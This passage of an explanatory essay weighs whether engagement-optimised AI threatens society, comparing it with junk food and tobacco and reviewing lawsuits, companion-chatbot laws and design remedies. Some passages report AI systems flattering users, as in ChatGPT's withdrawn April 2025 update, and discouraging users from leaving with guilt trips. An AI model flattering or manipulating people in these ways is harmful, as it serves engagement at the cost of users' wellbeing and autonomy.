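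Jedlička argues that such predictions leave out how people react. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, changes in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another, and little counteracts them. But people have often resisted technology that threatened them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Psychologists have also found that people who feel their freedom is threatened often try to win it back, so users could rebel against a controlling AI companion. If enough people act on a prediction of disaster, they can even prevent it.

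Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to spend money to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to organize. Supernormal stimuli pose a further problem for Jedlička's account, because people who enjoy their feed or AI companion may see nothing to resist, whereas textile workers could see that machines were taking their wages. Opposition would have to come from users who regret the time they spend, and from parents, partners and others who are also harmed. Many students would pay to be rid of TikTok, which suggests that such opposition can exist even among regular users.

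Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a risk only by those who survived it. Societies have often corrected course in time, but that doesn't guarantee they will again, especially if AI becomes more capable than people. Whether they do depends on how quickly a harm becomes visible and how long it takes to do lasting damage. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect slow recognition, but they don't estimate how long recognition or lasting damage would take.

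### How far does the comparison with junk food hold?

Yudkowsky and Miller use food to explain the danger of other products, and many writers now do the same with AI. There are several objections to this comparison, though each has a reply.

Unlike candy, which lacks the vitamins in fruit, a chatbot can provide the real good by giving correct advice, teaching a skill or helping someone prepare for a difficult conversation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can offer mentoring, therapy and education to far more people than human professionals could. Nobody can therefore judge an AI product only by how much people like it or use it. But a product can supply a real good and still do harm, as energy-dense food does. A student may get an excellent explanation from a chatbot every night and never learn to work through a problem alone. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to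 test what students can do without the chatbot.

Developers can also change an AI system much faster than evolution can change an appetite or a food company can change its customers' tastes. If a model flatters people too much, its developer can retrain it and update it for everyone at once, whereas a food company that finds a harmful ingredient has to change its factories and recall what it has already sold. But a developer can make a model more addictive just as quickly, and its incentives will determine which it does. Developers also can't recall models that anyone can download and run. Jedlička adds that early decisions about training can leave lasting traces in later models, so even a company that wants to change course may not be starting afresh.

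AI users differ a lot and get tired of things, which may limit the danger. In the British trial, relationship-seeking AI lost much of its advantage in engagement within a month. People tire of particular foods too, but they have to keep eating, whereas they can stop using a companion app altogether. The strongest counterargument is that AI can adapt to each user. Unlike a bakery, which sells everyone the same cake, a video feed could learn what bores a particular viewer and make something else. The viewer might then keep watching the feed despite tiring of individual clips. Whether this would work over months or years is unknown.

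People have raised similar alarms before. In the late eighteenth century, German writers warned that a "reading addiction" was making people idle and unfit for real life. In the 1930s and 1940s, American critics worried that radio thrillers were ruining children's sleep and nerves, and later critics compared television to a drug. Societies survived all three media, and few people now think novels endangered them.

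Those who worry about AI can reply that critics of earlier media were sometimes right about how people would behave. Television didn't ruin the United States, but it did come to fill about half of Americans' leisure time. Another possible reply is survivorship bias, since people could never look back on a medium that had destroyed their civilization. But partial disasters should be more common than total ones, so if entertainment could destroy a civilization, it should have seriously crippled at least a few countries by now, and it is hard to name one.

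That history is good evidence that societies can live with very absorbing entertainment made by people, but weaker evidence about AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier media changed how people made and spread culture but still needed people to do both. A novelist might take two years to write a book and learn only from sales and letters whether readers liked it, while an AI system could write a thousand versions in a day and keep the ones that hold readers longest.

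## Have people and institutions corrected for such stimuli before?

The most alarming predictions about AI assume that people will recognize the harm too late to correct it. The histories of earlier products give a rough test of that assumption, because they show how long people took to respond and how much their response helped.

### Smoking

Cigarettes make a useful comparison because companies profited from a habit-forming product while it killed their customers, and the record covers more than 70 years. They are not supernormal stimuli, since nicotine is a drug that acts directly on receptors in the brain.

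In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964, and a ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio took effect in 1971. In 1998 the major cigarette companies agreed to pay the states over $200 billion. The agreement also banned billboards and restricted sports sponsorship (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*).

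About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 11% in 2023. In 2014 the statistician Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964 and that tobacco control had prevented another 8 million early deaths. By that estimate, tobacco control prevented 8 million of 25.7 million deaths, or about 31%.

The response to smoking was slow partly because lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, and partly because tobacco companies spent years denying the evidence. Americans reacted faster to vaping. The share of high school students who used e-cigarettes reached 27.5% in 2019, four years after the popular brand Juul appeared, and fell to 7.8% by 2024. Regulators already had laws and agencies built for cigarettes, though the pandemic may also have helped by keeping teenagers away from their friends.

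### Sugar taxes and food rules

The British nutritionist John Yudkin warned about sugar in a popular book in 1972, but Britain did not tax sugary drinks until 2018. The tax exempts drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters. The government announced it two years in advance, which gave companies time to change their recipes. The share of drinks above the threshold fell from about half in 2015 to 15% in early 2019.

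A year after the tax began, households were buying as much soft drink as before but getting about 10% less sugar from it. Many companies had replaced sugar with artificial sweeteners, so buyers didn't need willpower to cut their sugar intake from these drinks. Researchers later linked the tax to an 8% relative fall in obesity among girls aged 10 and 11, but found no clear change in boys or younger children.

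Taxes can also work by raising prices. Mexicans bought about 7.6% less of the taxed drinks than expected in the two years after a tax took effect in 2014. In Philadelphia, sales of taxed drinks fell by 51% in the stores researchers studied, but people bought more outside the city, which reduced the net fall to 38%.

Governments have only recently begun to act on ultra-processed food as a category. Brazil advised people to avoid it in its 2014 dietary guidelines, and now limits how much of its school food budget can go to processed and ultra-processed products. The United States advised people to avoid highly processed food in its January 2026 guidelines. A 2025 California law will phase some ultra-processed foods out of school meals between 2029 and 2035.

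These rules may also target the wrong property. California's law defines the category as foods that contain certain additives and either have high levels of saturated fat, salt or sugar or contain a calorie-free sweetener. In the feeding trials, energy density and eating speed had the clearest effects on how much people ate. A manufacturer could remove the additives and sell food that is just as energy-dense and quick to eat. Schools could test for this by recording how many calories children eat before and after the change.

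### Drugs that change the appetite

Taxes and school rules change the food people can get, whereas GLP-1 drugs reduce how much they want to eat. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases when food arrives. It helps the pancreas release insulin, slows stomach emptying and acts on parts of the brain that control hunger. The body breaks it down within minutes, but semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, acts on the same receptors and stays in the body for weeks. It makes the signal to stop eating much stronger than a meal can. In that respect it resembles a supernormal stimulus, although it reaches the brain through the blood instead of the senses.

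In a 2021 trial of 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese, people on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. People on the highest dose of a newer drug, tirzepatide, lost 20.9% in 72 weeks. No tax or labeling rule has led to nearly as much weight loss among the people it reached.

The drugs spread quickly. In a November 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, 12% of American adults said they were taking one, for weight loss or another condition. Gallup found that the share of adults with obesity fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. People reported their own height and weight, and the poll can't show that the drugs caused the fall, but it happened as their use grew.

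The correction fades after treatment stops. People who stopped semaglutide after the 2021 trial regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. In a large study of American patients, about 65% of those without diabetes stopped within a year of starting. Nausea is common, and Wegovy's list price was over $1,000 a month when it went on sale in the United States. The drugs arrived after American obesity rates had been rising for about 40 years.

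GLP-1 drugs may weaken the desire for other rewards too. In a 2025 trial of 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, those who took low doses of semaglutide for nine weeks craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, but they drank on about as many days. In an earlier trial of 127 patients, a related drug, exenatide, did not reduce heavy drinking overall. Evidence about gambling and shopping is mostly anecdotal, so it is too early to treat these drugs as a general remedy for supernormal stimuli.

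### Commitment tools and phone rules

People can also restrict their own choices in advance. In a trial in the Philippines, economists offered smokers a savings account on the condition that they would lose the money if they failed a nicotine test six months later. 11% signed up. A year later, smokers who had received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass a test than those who had not. If the offer helped only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11).

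Phone apps can add a smaller obstacle. The app one sec makes users wait a few seconds before another app opens. In a 2023 study of 280 users, they gave up opening the other app 36% of the time, and after six weeks they tried to open it 37% less often. But the study had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to install one sec. In the American experiment on social media, a much broader group used time limits when researchers guided them through the setup.

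Schools can impose a limit on everyone at once, so no student misses out by being the only one offline. In a trial with about 17,000 Indian college students, collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student up about three percentile points. In a comparison of 30 English schools, students at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day, but their total phone time and well-being were no different. The rules seem to protect time in class more than they change what students do at home.

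### Australia's age limit

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compared children's use before the rule with their use about three months later. The sample was 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, according to Internet Retailing.

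| Children under 16 | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Account ownership fell more than use did, which suggests that some children kept watching without an account. The fall in the feeling of missing out is promising because that feeling gives people a reason to stay on an app they would prefer everyone to leave. But the rule made some parents less aware of what their children did online, especially parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12.

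A separate study of 408 adolescents found the same weak early effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that over 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, many through fake or borrowed accounts. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. If use normally rises with age, a before-and-after comparison may understate the ban's effect. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports no clear change in children's use of AI chatbots, so they don't seem to have replaced social media with chatbots.

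Most children kept or recreated their accounts, and eSafety says the main reason is the platforms' weak age checks. Three months is too short to judge the policy, but the results show that passing a law doesn't by itself stop people from using a product.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

American law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video on its own. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that this protection does not automatically cover claims about design. The law protects companies from responsibility for other people's content, so it may offer less protection to a company whose AI system writes the content itself.

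In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The judge later ordered the company to pay $567 million more and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

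In the largest case, states began investigating Instagram in 2021, sued in 2023 and reached a settlement with Meta on August 26, 2026, subject to court approval. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement's limits on users under 18, which only a parent can lift, depend partly on whether rival platforms accept similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

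| | Meta alone | If rivals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit on Facebook and Instagram | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payment to the states | at least $12 billion | about $17 billion |

Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, offer them a feed that isn't personalized, and interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use. Longer breaks follow after 60 and 90 minutes of total use, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

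A company that restrains itself alone may lose users to one that doesn't, and making the terms depend on rivals addresses that problem. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Critics quoted by Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, doubt that some of the terms would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them.

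The $17 billion is unlikely to change Meta's incentives much. Spread over ten years, it comes to $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Larger damages could still come from the thousands of other cases, but many defendants are settling before a jury decides. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson as saying that plaintiffs have trouble proving that a specific feature harmed them. Settlements avoid that question, so they set no legal precedent and leave less evidence about which features do harm.

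As of December 2026, it was too early to tell whether the Meta terms had helped. Earlier limits on gaming had discouraging results. South Korea blocked children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. for ten years, then repealed the rule after studies found little effect on sleep. China limited children's gaming in 2019, and a study of billions of hours of play found no evidence that heavy gaming fell afterward. Restrictions on likes and autoplay change the product itself, so they may work better than a time limit that a child can avoid by using another account.

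### Laws on AI companions

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users it knows are minors, a company must also give reminders to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

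California was one of twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026, though most take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Many also require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation of minors or against rewards for using the product more. A newer New York law bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, penalties can include shutting down the chatbot.

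China's rules go further and cover adults too. Since July 15, 2026, companies may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their relationships with other people. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. When a user shows signs of dependence, the service must display reminders for every two hours of continuous use. It must also let people leave promptly, without prolonging the conversation to keep them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at about $30,000, which is tiny for a large company, but the authorities can also order a service to close.

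Companies responded before the rules took effect. ByteDance announced that Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, would close its feature for creating AI personas, and Alibaba made a similar announcement about Qwen. But Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that users protested at losing their chat histories. There is no good evidence yet on whether these changes, or any American companion law, made users less dependent or better off.

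Some of the requirements seem unlikely to have much effect. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so a reminder after two or three hours would reach only the heaviest users. Disclosure may not prevent attachment either, since participants in the four-week British trial became attached to a system they knew was AI. China's rule on leaving is more promising because it bans a specific practice that researchers have measured. They could check whether the ban works by repeating the farewell test on apps in China and elsewhere.

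Exemptions are another weakness. Most of the American laws exclude chatbots built for business or other narrow purposes, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write rules that exempt some of their key products. Most Britons who had used AI for companionship turned to general-purpose systems, so a law aimed only at dedicated companion apps would miss most of this use.

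### Designing for approval that lasts

Developers can also change what they train their models to achieve. Ratings collected just after a conversation favor whatever pleases people immediately, including warmth, which lost much of its appeal within a month in the British trial. Developers could instead ask people a month later whether the conversations had been worth their time, and train the model to predict those answers.

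This would be harder than training on immediate ratings. Someone who has 20 conversations a month would give one delayed rating instead of 20 quick ones, and the developer couldn't easily tell which conversation was responsible for it. People may also drop out before the survey, and those who do are probably less satisfied. Even long-term approval of a product doesn't guarantee that people are better off, so a developer would still need to check sleep, time with friends or other outcomes that matter to users.

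In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Users complained, and three days after the release the company began withdrawing the update, explaining that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. But correcting a model can drive away users who liked it as it was. When OpenAI replaced an older model in August 2025, many users missed its warmth, and the company soon brought the older model back for paying customers.

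Letting users set the tone, as ChatGPT already does, would avoid forcing one level of warmth on everyone. But people may choose whatever appeals to them in the moment, as they do with food. A setting would protect them better if they chose it in advance and had to wait a day before making the companion warmer, just as a time limit works best when people can't cancel it instantly.

Removing guilt trips and other appeals that discourage users from leaving should be the easiest remedy. Users are unlikely to miss them, and in De Freitas's experiments such messages made people angry and more inclined to quit. Before each release, a developer could test the model with thousands of simulated goodbyes and block the release if the model discouraged users from leaving. Companies that profit from longer conversations still have a short-term reason not to do this, so an outside audit would help.

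### Does AI leave less time or provide better tools?

The gap between an early warning and a major response has shortened considerably.

| Product | Early warning | Major response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, US | Cancer studies, 1950 | National settlement, 1998 | 48 years |
| Sugary drinks, Britain | Yudkin's book, 1972 | Tax, 2018 | 46 years |
| Ultra-processed food, US | First randomized trial, 2019 | New dietary guidelines, 2026 | 7 years |
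| Social media, US | State investigation, 2021 | Meta settlement, 2026 | 5 years |
| AI companions, California | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, 2024 | SB 243 in force, 2026 | just over 1 year |

The trend would probably hold if different dates were chosen. But responding to a stimulus doesn't always correct the problem. Smoking fell and British drinks lost much of their sugar, but there is little or no evidence that the more recent responses have worked. Lawmakers acted quickly on AI partly because they regretted acting slowly on social media, and they may be less alert to a harm that looks different.

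The case for alarm is that even these shorter gaps may be too long. The states took five years to go from investigating Instagram to settling with Meta, long enough for a developer to release several generations of models. If a rule bans one manipulative feature, companies may just switch to another, especially if they use automated search to find whatever keeps people engaged. Australian children got around their age limit within three months, and Doubao had another companion app ready before China's rules took effect.

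AI also gives people new tools for correction. Auditors can test thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to harm, and software that users run themselves can change what a platform shows them. In a 2025 experiment led by the computer scientist Tiziano Piccardi, a browser tool used a language model to reorder people's feeds on X without the platform's cooperation. When the tool reduced their exposure to hostile political content, people felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale. A similar tool could lower the ranking of clips that a user tends to regret watching.

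These tools work best on harms that show up quickly in a system's behavior. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious within days, so OpenAI could fix it within days. Software can't speed up the onset of a disease or the loss of a friendship, and simulated users can't experience either. To study slow harms, researchers still need to follow real people for years, preferably starting before nearly everyone uses the product, so that they can compare users with non-users.
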